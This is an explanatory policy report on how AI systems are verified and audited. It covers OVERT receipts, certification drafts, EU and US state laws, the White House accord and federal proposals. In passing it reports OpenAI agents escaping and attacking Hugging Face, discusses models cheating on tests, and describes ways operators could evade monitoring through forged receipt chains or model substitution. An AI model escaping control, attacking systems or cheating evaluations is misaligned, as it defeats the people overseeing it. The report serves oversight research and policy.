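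- hashes of the input and the output, but not the text;
- the result of the controls: the software evaluated 14 rules, none of them triggered, a check for patient data leaving the system passed, and the software allowed the reply;
- a signature from the operator (the organisation running the AI) and another from a witness;
- the receipt's place in a chain, in which each receipt holds the hash of the one before.

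An insurer examining this receipt a year later can check the signatures to confirm that whoever held the two keys signed exactly this record and that nobody has altered it since. If the organisation hands over the original note, the insurer can hash it to confirm that it is the same one. In a longer chain, the insurer would also notice if a receipt were missing from the middle.

The insurer cannot establish that the record is true. In the specimen, two dates appear to conflict, probably by accident. Besides the time, it has an "epoch token" that looks like a count of milliseconds since the start of 1970, a common way for computers to store time. Read that way, the token gives a time on June 10, exactly 24 hours before the stated time. This is harmless in a demonstration, but it shows that a valid signature can cover conflicting dates. The operator also supplies the model's name as text, so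 the receipt does not protect against model substitution. *AIR v1* (2026), an internet draft from July, tries to address this by tying each answer to the model's identity and the state of the machine.

The value of the second signature depends on who the witness is. OVERT has four assurance levels:

1. The operator declares its own controls.
2. The controls actively run on each request.
3. The system signs and chains its receipts, but the operator controls the notary that does this.
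4. The notary is outside the operator's control, and an independent assessor checks the claim.

At level 3, an operator could discard an embarrassing receipt, rebuild all the later ones and have its own notary sign them again. An outsider could expose this only if they had kept one of the original receipts. GLACIS's *The OVERT conformance ladder for AI conformity assessment* describes level 4 as the level that regulators and insurers can rely on, and acknowledges that the company's own product reaches only level 3. Braidwood's launch post, however, describes level 4 as "hardware-rooted". That is a different guarantee, because an operator can own a secure chip without involving anyone independent. A buyer would need to ask which guarantee a level 4 certificate provides.

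### A control can run and still fail

Suppose the rule about patient data checks for ten-digit patient numbers, and a note contains a name and address instead. The note passes the check, so the patient's data leaves even though the receipt is accurate.

Even good controls miss some problems. Vaara, an open-source program that checks AI agents' actions against a policy and signs a record, or receipt, of each decision, has an optional classifier for spotting attacks. In tests, the classifier caught 85.6% of attacks and wrongly flagged 5.1% of harmless actions. If it were the only defense against 1,000 similar attacks, about 144 would get through at that rate, each with a valid receipt. Braidwood's therapy app could likewise have produced fifty valid receipts while the conversation got worse, unless one of the controls was designed to detect this.

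OVERT partly addresses this by requiring safety claims to come with sample sizes and confidence intervals that an auditor can reproduce. If an assessor checks a random sample of conversations for leaked data, receipts make the sample more trustworthy, because the operator has already committed to the records. The result still depends on the assessor recognising a leak and on the operator having issued receipts for everything.

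The second condition may not hold. According to Vaara's *Adaptive AI Agent Execution Layer for risk scoring, audit trails*, which describes an earlier release, OVERT receipts are off by default, and if the software fails to write one, it logs the failure and lets the action proceed. This is reasonable for a business that cannot stop work whenever its record-keeping breaks, but it means that a missing receipt doesn't prove that nothing happened. Vaara numbers its receipts so that an auditor can detect gaps.

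### Who controls OVERT, and who uses it

GLACIS wrote the first draft of OVERT and sells software that produces the receipts. It has filed three provisional US patent applications on methods in the standard, two of them six days before publication. In its *Intellectual Property Rights Policy* (2026), GLACIS irrevocably promises not to assert these patents against anyone whose product conforms to OVERT, including competitors.

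The patent promise covers only versions of the standard that GLACIS or a successor publishes. A competitor who improved the format by departing from the standard would lose that protection, and the policy advises anyone in that position to check whether they infringe a patent. The policy also states that no single company controls registration or certification, but GLACIS is the publisher and the contact for patents and contributions.

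Working code exists for OVERT. GLACIS's *Verify an OVERT proof* offers a program that checks receipts offline and says a vendor-neutral version is still being built. Vaara is the only known outside implementation. Its October 29 release still lists OVERT 1.0, four months after version 1.1 appeared. Vaara writes its records in a compact binary format, whereas GLACIS's sample is text, so a program that reads only one format could not check the other. OVERT permits several technical profiles, which makes it easier to adopt but weakens the case for a common format.

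No organisation is publicly known to rely on OVERT receipts in production, and there is no public report of independent testers trying to break the scheme. OVERT is therefore a prototype on the seven-level status scale.

### The Certisyn draft

Certisyn, Joel Hillier's company, proposes to certify how an organisation governs its use of AI, rather than what happened to each request. Hillier submitted the first version of the internet draft describing this proposal in May 2026 and the third in August. The draft expires on February 13, 2027, and no IETF group has adopted it.

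An independent "issuing partner" would compare an organisation's claims with evidence in eight areas, including its inventory of AI systems, access controls and incident response. The partner would then issue a certificate and publish its hash on a public ledger. The certificate gives each area one of three levels, which require at least three, six or twelve months of evidence. The overall level is the lowest of the eight "unless otherwise asserted", and this exception could defeat the purpose of the rule.

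Suppose a bank declares 12 AI systems, but its network logs show that employees use 15. The bank has approved exceptions for two of the other three. Hillier requires the same evidence always to produce the same result but doesn't publish the scoring method, so another auditor could not work out from the draft whether the bank passes. An outsider could confirm that the certificate existed in a certain form on a certain date, but not that it followed from the evidence.

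The second version added a sensible requirement about testing, after an incident that sounds like the escape of OpenAI's agents in July. At the highest level, an organisation must confirm in real time that an AI system under test stays within its permitted limits; this is only recommended at the two lower levels. The third version made editorial changes.

The draft includes no code or test suite and names no issuing partner, and no one is known to have implemented or used it. It only partly qualifies as a published specification, because others could not build the whole scheme from it.

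### MAI-1 and AGS-1

Ryan Fields is the sole author of two papers with more ambitious proposals. *The Model Attestation Interface (MAI-1)* (Fields, 2026) proposes that AI systems supply evidence on request that they run on genuine hardware and that the model is in a certified internal state, along with evidence of where the model came from. The internal state would have to meet fixed thresholds on measures such as how far the model's data has drifted. Systems would pass or fail at one of three levels, for research, commercial use and regulated use.

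Much of this builds on existing IETF formats, which is a good way to start. Fields also says that passing would not guarantee safe behaviour, just as a financial audit does not guarantee that a company will stay solvent. But Fields calls any system in a regulated setting without the scheme's evidence "non-compliant by construction", though no regulator or standards body has adopted the scheme. Fields presents it as a candidate for harmonisation and maps its evidence to three draft European standards, but anyone can draw up such a map without the standards committee's involvement.

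Outsiders would struggle to test the proposal because Fields keeps the reference implementation and some of the algorithms in a private version. The companion paper on the overall architecture, *AGS-1 Auburn Governance Stack Architecture Specification* (Fields, 2026), forbids commercial use without a licence and any modification without written consent. Fields hopes that members of standards committees will read it, but committees work by amending text, so they would need permission first. Neither paper has a known outside implementer or user. Like the Certisyn draft, they fall somewhere between an idea and a full specification.

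### Standards for managing AI

The best-known standards in the field cover how organisations manage AI. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, describes an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews an organisation should have. The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also published in 2023, organises similar work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. It is voluntary, and organisations cannot be certified against it.

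The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) illustrate how auditors use such material. An auditor confirms that a policy exists, that a senior manager has approved it and that staff have been trained, then interviews engineers and reads records. Reports under ISO/IEC 42001 count as evidence. The auditor should also make a few more technical checks, such as comparing the company's list of models with its training logs and verifying that the company signs model files before using them.

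For the clinical notes, such an audit could establish that the organisation has a policy on patient data, reviews it every year and has put someone in charge. The OVERT receipt could establish that a particular check ran on a particular note. Neither establishes that the check works. The management audit is easier to pass with good paperwork, but it can reveal that nobody is responsible for fixing a broken rule, which no receipt would show.

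NIST may eventually ask for more technical evidence. Fields writes in AGS-1 that NIST had published only an outline of its security controls for AI systems by January 2026, and that none of its AI documents specified a cryptographic check as of March. Fields has an interest in finding such a gap, but the description fits the voluntary framework. Slides from DigiCert, which issues digital certificates, describe an "AI agent passport" that the company contributed to NIST's cybersecurity centre. The passport would be a signed credential recording an agent's identity, permissions and the origin of its model. NIST is not known to have adopted it.

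### Europe's first harmonised standard

The EU has gone furthest in giving an AI standard legal effect. EN 18286 describes a quality management system for providers of high-risk AI. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) listing shows that the approval stage closed on June 11. According to Digital Policy Alert, the standard became applicable on October 14, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that providers who follow the standard will be presumed to comply with Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires such a system.

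Most of the other standards are late. Politis' *Σε πλήρη εφαρμογή η Πράξη της ΕΕ για την ΤΝ*, citing a European Parliament research note, reports that the Commission originally wanted the standards by April 2025, then by August, and that the standards bodies missed both dates. In October 2026, EN 18286 was still the only harmonised standard. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, counts 18 published documents from the responsible committee and 35 in development, though many of these were never meant to have legal effect. CEN-CENELEC's draft cybersecurity standard, *prEN 18282*, reached the enquiry stage in May and is due in January 2027.

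Developing standards faster also has drawbacks. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure that lets some AI standards skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry, leaving members' comments for the next edition. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness from the bodies that write the standards, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

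| Document | What an outsider could check | Code and tests | Known outside use | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OVERT | That someone signed a record of a control and its result | Working verifier; neutral version unfinished | One implementer, no production user | Prototype |
| Certisyn draft | That a certificate existed on a given date | None in the draft | None | Partial specification |
| MAI-1 and AGS-1 | A model's hardware, internal state and origin | Reference implementation is private | None | Partial specification |
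| NIST framework | Mostly policies and records | Not certifiable | Other frameworks build on it | Official voluntary guidance |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Mostly policies and records | Audits | Auditors accept reports under it | Recognised standard |
| EN 18286 | A provider's quality management | Audits | Cited in EU law since October 2026 | Recognised standard |

### Are these specifications premature?

Publishing a specification early can help organizations adopt a shared format. If 40 hospitals used the same receipt format, an insurer could check them all with one program. Published code and test cases also let outsiders look for flaws. Vaara reports that a second, independent program reproduced the expected results for one of its record formats using only the public test files.

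Legislators also need a specification to cite. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the duties on high-risk AI were postponed partly because, according to the official reasons, harmonised standards arrived late. An imperfect specification in 2024 might have prevented part of that delay.

Braidwood cites the success of Certificate Transparency, which created public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Certificate Transparency spread largely because browser makers began to reject certificates that were not in the logs. Nobody yet rejects an AI system for lacking a receipt, though large insurers or government buyers could.

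The first objection is that there are many competing formats. Between June and August 2026, authors submitted at least five internet drafts for signed records of AI decisions or answers. They include *Acta Signed Receipts* (2026), *AIR v1* and *Vaara Receipt* (2026), whose developer also implements OVERT. Lucid's planned testbed will issue signed receipts too. A format can also change quickly. According to *SCITT AI-Agent Action Receipts* (2026), its second version may reject some receipts that were valid under the first, which is awkward for evidence that a company may need to keep for years.

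Specifications backed by several companies seem more likely to last. Staff from Google, Nvidia and the security firm HiddenLayer announced, through an industry foundation, a common format for signing model files (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025). The format covers a file's identity, not what happens when a model runs. AMD, Intel, Microsoft, OPAQUE and the Technology Innovation Institute developed TRACE, which uses secure hardware to record which software ran and under which policies. In August its backers handed it to the Linux Foundation (2026), so no single vendor controls it. The foundation reports nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks. That suggests real interest, but automated systems often download the same package repeatedly, so the figure is a poor guide to how many organisations use TRACE.

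A more serious risk is that customers may be falsely reassured. *AI Attestation Receipts* (2026) states that a receipt does not show that a decision was correct, safe or lawful, but a customer who sees a "verified" badge is unlikely to read this caveat. Vendors have little reason to correct the misunderstanding, since the badge is part of what they sell.

A law that required only "signed records" would make this worse, because a company could comply with receipts from a notary it controls. Legislators could instead require an independent notary, public test cases and regular measurement of how often the controls fail, and leave the format open.

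## What do laws and agreements require to be proved?

None of the main laws on advanced AI in Europe and the United States requires technical proof of how a developer trained a model or which model is answering the public. They mostly require developers to write down how they manage risks, publish much of what they write, report serious accidents and avoid false statements. Illinois will also require a yearly independent audit starting in 2028.

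| Instrument | What the developer must disclose | To whom | Who checks | Technical proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, through its code of practice | A risk framework and a detailed report on each model | The EU's AI Office, with summaries for the public where necessary | The AI Office, and outside evaluators with some exemptions | None, but the report includes samples from tests |
| California's SB 53 | A risk framework, a report on each model, serious incidents, and summaries of risks from internal use | The public and the state's Office of Emergency Services | The Office reviews incidents; the Attorney General can sue | None |
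| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same, plus a statement of who owns the company | The public and a new office in the Department of Financial Services | The new office reviews incidents; the Attorney General can sue | None |
| Illinois's SB 315, in stages from January 2027 | Much the same, plus an audit report | The public, the state's emergency agency and the Attorney General | An independent auditor, every year from 2028 | None |
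| White House accord | Nothing | Nobody | An outside auditor or evaluator that the company chooses | None |

### Testing during development in the EU

The AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly those that match or exceed the most advanced models. It presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part of a code of practice that covers these models. The experts who led its drafting assumed that it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years. They wanted the Commission to update the threshold, consider measures of capability, and give companies a quick way to contest the presumption.

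The code is voluntary. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a company can follow it or show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

A company that signs the code must test its models during development at "trigger points", which it chooses and must justify to the AI Office. A trigger point might be a date, an amount of training computation, a new group of users or an increase in inference computation. These tests are lighter, can be automated and need not meet the code's full standards for evaluations. Before release, the company must carry out a full risk assessment, and it may release the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. This is the closest any of these laws comes to stage reviews, but the company reviews itself, and the rule on trigger points does not require it to save the checkpoint it tested.

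A company normally gives the AI Office a report on its model by the time the model goes on the market. The report outlines the training method, describes the versions in service and their hidden instructions, and explains why the company considers the risks acceptable. The company may redact it only where national security law requires.

It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. If a model cheated in 10% of its attempts, five samples would include at least one case of cheating only 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). If it cheated in 1% of attempts, the figure would be about 5%, and the AI Office would need about 300 samples for a 95% chance of seeing one. The Office can ask for more samples, but the company draws them, and a dishonest company could keep drawing until it got a set that looked good. Publishing a Merkle root of all the transcripts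 before the AI Office chose which ones to see would prevent this, but the code's reporting rules do not require it.

According to the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page on Kris Yotam's wiki, a company must also involve outside evaluators before release unless its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies or it cannot find a qualified evaluator. After release, the company must normally give some outside evaluators free access to its most capable version, the model's reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases. METR had weaker terms when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report, because Anthropic could have vetoed publication.

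The code partly covers changes after testing. If a company deliberately changes a model in a way that seriously undermines its safety argument, it must update the report before releasing the change. The code's examples include further post-training, new tools and more inference computation. A company that quietly switched to a compressed copy could argue that the model's abilities had not changed enough to count, and outsiders would have no record they could use to dispute this.

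The Commission's powers to demand information, gain access to models and order recalls began on August 2, 2026, a year after the duties took effect. With access and enough staff, the Commission could repeat a company's tests. The drafters recommended expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people.

The 2026 amendment to the Act, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed separate duties on high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. According to The National Law Review, some of these duties will now apply from December 2027 and others from August 2028.

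### Three similar state laws

The California, New York and Illinois laws share most of their wording. All three define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the 2023 executive order that President Trump revoked. That order had required developers to report such training runs to the federal government.

The states count the operations used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards a model's total. A developer that uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and another 3 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning has therefore built a frontier model. None of the three laws requires developers to document how they calculated the total, although the total is one of the easier things to check from a training transcript. Most of the duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

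California's law has applied since January 2026. According to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must publish a framework that covers topics such as its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its use of outside assessors and its protection of unreleased weights. With each new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state a confidential summary of the risks from using its models internally. It must report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone, within 15 days. If lives are in imminent danger, it must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

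The rule against false statements comes closest to covering model substitution. A developer that published safety results for one model and then served another might have made a misleading statement about catastrophic risk. But the Attorney General would first have to discover the substitution, and the developer would have a defence if it had acted reasonably and in good faith. Without technical evidence, the state would probably depend on whistleblowers. California and Illinois protect them, but New York's act has no whistleblower section.

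California's legislators considered outside verification only in deciding whom the law covers. By January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update definitions such as "frontier model". It must consider whether anyone besides the developer could verify that a model meets them.

New York's governor signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. It also creates an office, funded by large developers, to administer the law. The office may consider additional reporting requirements that would improve safety and transparency. It might be able to use this power to make developers publish a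 hash of each model they test and release, though a developer might challenge that in court.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a yearly audit, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues describe in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) as a significant step beyond the California and New York laws. The bill passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July.

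From January 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor who has experience working with experts in frontier AI safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, but the developer can pay for the audit as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. The developer therefore chooses and pays its own auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did under the old system.

The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. To protect its secrets, the developer can require the auditor to read the material at the developer's premises and forbid copying or note-taking. The auditor reports on whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any serious departures, and assesses the developer's internal controls.

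Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the law as a move from developers' own documents to independent verification. The law does make the checker independent, but the auditor may still work mainly from the developer's documents. The audit section doesn't mention checkpoints, re-runs or proof of which model is in service, though an auditor could argue that some of these are reasonably necessary. The audit report must at least describe the methods used and the kind of information the auditor examined, so readers will be able to tell a technical audit from a review of paperwork.

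The law requires large developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". Software could compare these claims across developers and years, but it could not determine whether they were true.

An auditor also checks compliance with rules that the developer largely wrote. Suppose a developer's framework allows release if a model scores below 80% on a test of biological weapons knowledge, and the model scores 79%. The auditor can confirm that the developer ran the test and followed its framework. The law does not require the auditor to assess whether 80% was a sensible limit.

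Even the state may not see the full audit report. The developer sends a redacted copy to the emergency agency and the Attorney General, and may keep its redactions when they ask for access. The audit section gives the state no right to an unredacted copy, though legislators evidently expected it to have one sometimes, because the law exempts any unredacted copy the state holds from freedom of information requests.

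The fines are small. A first violation costs at most $1 million, about 18 hours of revenue for the smallest company covered, and later violations cost up to $3 million. A developer could easily gain more than that by skipping a test that would delay a release by a week. Developers probably have more to fear from bad publicity and private lawsuits over actual harm.

Qualified auditors may also be hard to find. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, and safety researchers may lack audit experience or the necessary independence.

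### The White House accord

In late September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page agreement with President Trump, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft and Amazon attended but did not visibly sign. The text, which the blogger Zvi (thezvi) reproduces with a slightly altered title, lists "four layers of controls and audits" that each company should have:

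1. Internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that makes sure these controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

A reporter asked Trump whether the accord was binding. "I think it's morally binding, yeah," he replied.

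The critic in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* used to negotiate agreements for CFIUS, the government committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks. By law, those agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The critic argues that the AI safety accord leaves all four requirements to others. The companies wrote that they "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers, and a government lawyer would strike out both words because nobody can show that a company has broken such a promise. According to the critic, the companies make a firm commitment, using "will", only when they agree to meet regularly to set safety standards.

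Zvi thinks that sentence is the most important in the document. Companies had worried that discussing common safety standards might break antitrust law, and an agreement made at the White House greatly reduces the risk that the government will sue them for it. Meta, Nvidia and xAI also signed, although they had opposed a standards group that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning. Zvi expects the companies to follow the agreement because its provisions are so basic.

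The accord is slightly firmer than the critic suggests, since it ends with the statement that the companies "are committed to doing this". But it has no deadlines, no definition of an independent auditor and no duty to publish anything. A signatory could hire a friendly auditor, keep the report secret and still comply. Having the right committee doesn't guarantee much either. Zvi notes that OpenAI already had one when its agents attacked Hugging Face, and that the committee was either kept uninformed or failed to act. The accord is ineffective as a means of verification, even if it helps cooperation. It could still lead to something stronger, because the signatories accept that it may make sense to write the four layers into law.

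### Proposals for a federal law

In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models. By August the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation had written that his administration was regularly blocking releases based on unspecified criteria, so the review may have become less voluntary in practice.

OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law the day after the order. The law would turn the main state requirements into national ones and override the states' own laws. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests AI models, would have to evaluate each frontier model before release. CAISI could not block the release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without the evaluation.

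The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, warns that Congress could quickly abolish the state laws while the tests, definitions and qualified assessors meant to replace them are still years away. It also questions whether the country needs a new industry of private assessors to examine about five companies, when a government team might be faster and more independent. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed letting the government block or reverse a release that failed its tests.

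The draft Great American AI Act, which appeared around the same time, seems to be the bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would rely on state-licensed verifiers.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published in August, is the most detailed of these plans about who checks. It covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The government would set minimum standards for their safety frameworks, then check whether each framework was good enough and whether the developer followed it. A federal examiner could therefore reject the 80% limit in the Illinois example.

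ARI would start with government examiners because it sees no healthy market of private verifiers yet. If one develops, each developer would face two examinations for every type of risk. At first, the government would do one and a verifier chosen by the developer would do the other. Later, a private verifier assigned by the government would take over the government's examination. Developers would pay into a fund that the regulator controls, no verifier could earn more than a set share of its income from one developer, and verifiers would have to rotate. This plan adopts two of the main changes from the Gujarat experiment: central payment and, for half the private examinations, assignment by the regulator. Passing an examination would not protect a developer from lawsuits.

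Developers would also file confidential quarterly reports on how far AI is automating their own research. These would include figures that examiners can audit, such as the share of computing power used without human direction and the share of its results that a person checks. ARI does not specify how examiners would audit these figures. Measuring the first one reliably is similar to the problem that network taps and workload records are meant to solve.

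The Chip Security Act, a bill first introduced in 2025, is the main federal proposal that would require a technical measurement. It would make exporters of advanced AI chips include a way to verify each chip's location.

None of these proposals had become law by early December. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Transformer judged that this made strong AI legislation much more likely, although Trump would still have to sign it. Before the election, Zvi expected another attempt, in the old Congress's final weeks, to suspend state AI laws. California's law expressly yields to conflicting federal law, so a federal override could remove the existing duties before any federal ones replaced them. Outside Congress, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) proposes limits on development and deployment that outsiders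 could verify and audit.

### How far each mechanism has got

| Mechanism | Specified | Tested | In production | Required by law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committed checkpoints | Several designs, no common format | By their designers, on models of up to 14 billion parameters | No known use | No |
| Training-run assessment | In outline, with no standard for passing | Four-month pilot agreed in November 2026 | No | No, but the EU code has developers test their own models during development |
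| Model identity | Several methods, no standard for a faithful replay | On open models and some commercial services | Rare | No, but the EU code requires a written description of each version |
| Proof of inference | Yes, with public code | By its developers, on a model of about 400 billion parameters | No | No |
| Independent audit | General auditing standards, none specific to frontier models | Voluntary reviews, such as METR's | Yes, where the company agrees | In Illinois from 2028; the EU code requires outside evaluators, with exemptions |

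Auditing is the only verification mechanism that legislators have made compulsory, and it is also the least technical. An audit can begin with people and documents, and every large company already undergoes a financial audit.

The gap for proof of inference exists mostly because the methods are immature. An honest provider's ordinary replies would usually fail FlashProve's strict test. Cost is a smaller obstacle if providers have to prove only a small sample of their replies.

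The main obstacles to assessing training runs are secrecy and the shortage of assessors. Illinois partly addresses secrecy, because its auditors will read confidential material without taking it away. Legislators could extend this arrangement to training data and intermediate checkpoints.

Proving a closed model's identity by replay requires an independent laboratory with the right to hold the weights or supervise the replay at the developer's premises. No law grants that right, so no such institution exists.

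The lack of committed checkpoints is harder to explain on technical grounds, since hashes reveal no secrets and a company that can afford to train a very large model can afford to store its checkpoints. The most likely explanation is political. The most ambitious plans for committed checkpoints are designed for treaties, and no government has agreed to such a treaty. Lawmakers who write rules for companies have so far focused on disclosure.

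### Should the law name the method?

Many people who favour strict oversight would oppose a law that required any of these techniques by name. They want legislators to specify the result and let developers and auditors work out how to demonstrate it. Ball and Fathom base their markets for verifiers on this idea. The EU code similarly recognises that a company may find a more efficient way to achieve equal or better safety, and it lets companies replace some of the listed security measures with others that meet the same objectives.

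The history of inference proofs supports this view. In May 2026 Ansari still thought they were years away, and FlashProve appeared that November. A statute written in May would probably have left them out or named a method that was obsolete before the law took effect. Companies would then have had to maintain the old method for inspectors while using a better one themselves.

If a law requires an outcome, somebody has to be able to measure it. Otherwise, the developer decides whether it has complied. METR's reviewers, for example, could not confidently confirm that catastrophic risk at Anthropic was low, even with access to the company's internal report. A narrower goal works better. A law could require a developer to be able to show a qualified auditor that the model it tested is the one it serves, and let the two of them choose between replay, secure chips and cryptographic proof.

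Legislators can wait to choose a method of proof, but they lose evidence for every year in which they do not require developers to publish hashes of their checkpoints and keep the files. If a developer did not publish hashes of its checkpoints in 2027, no later method can prove what they contained.
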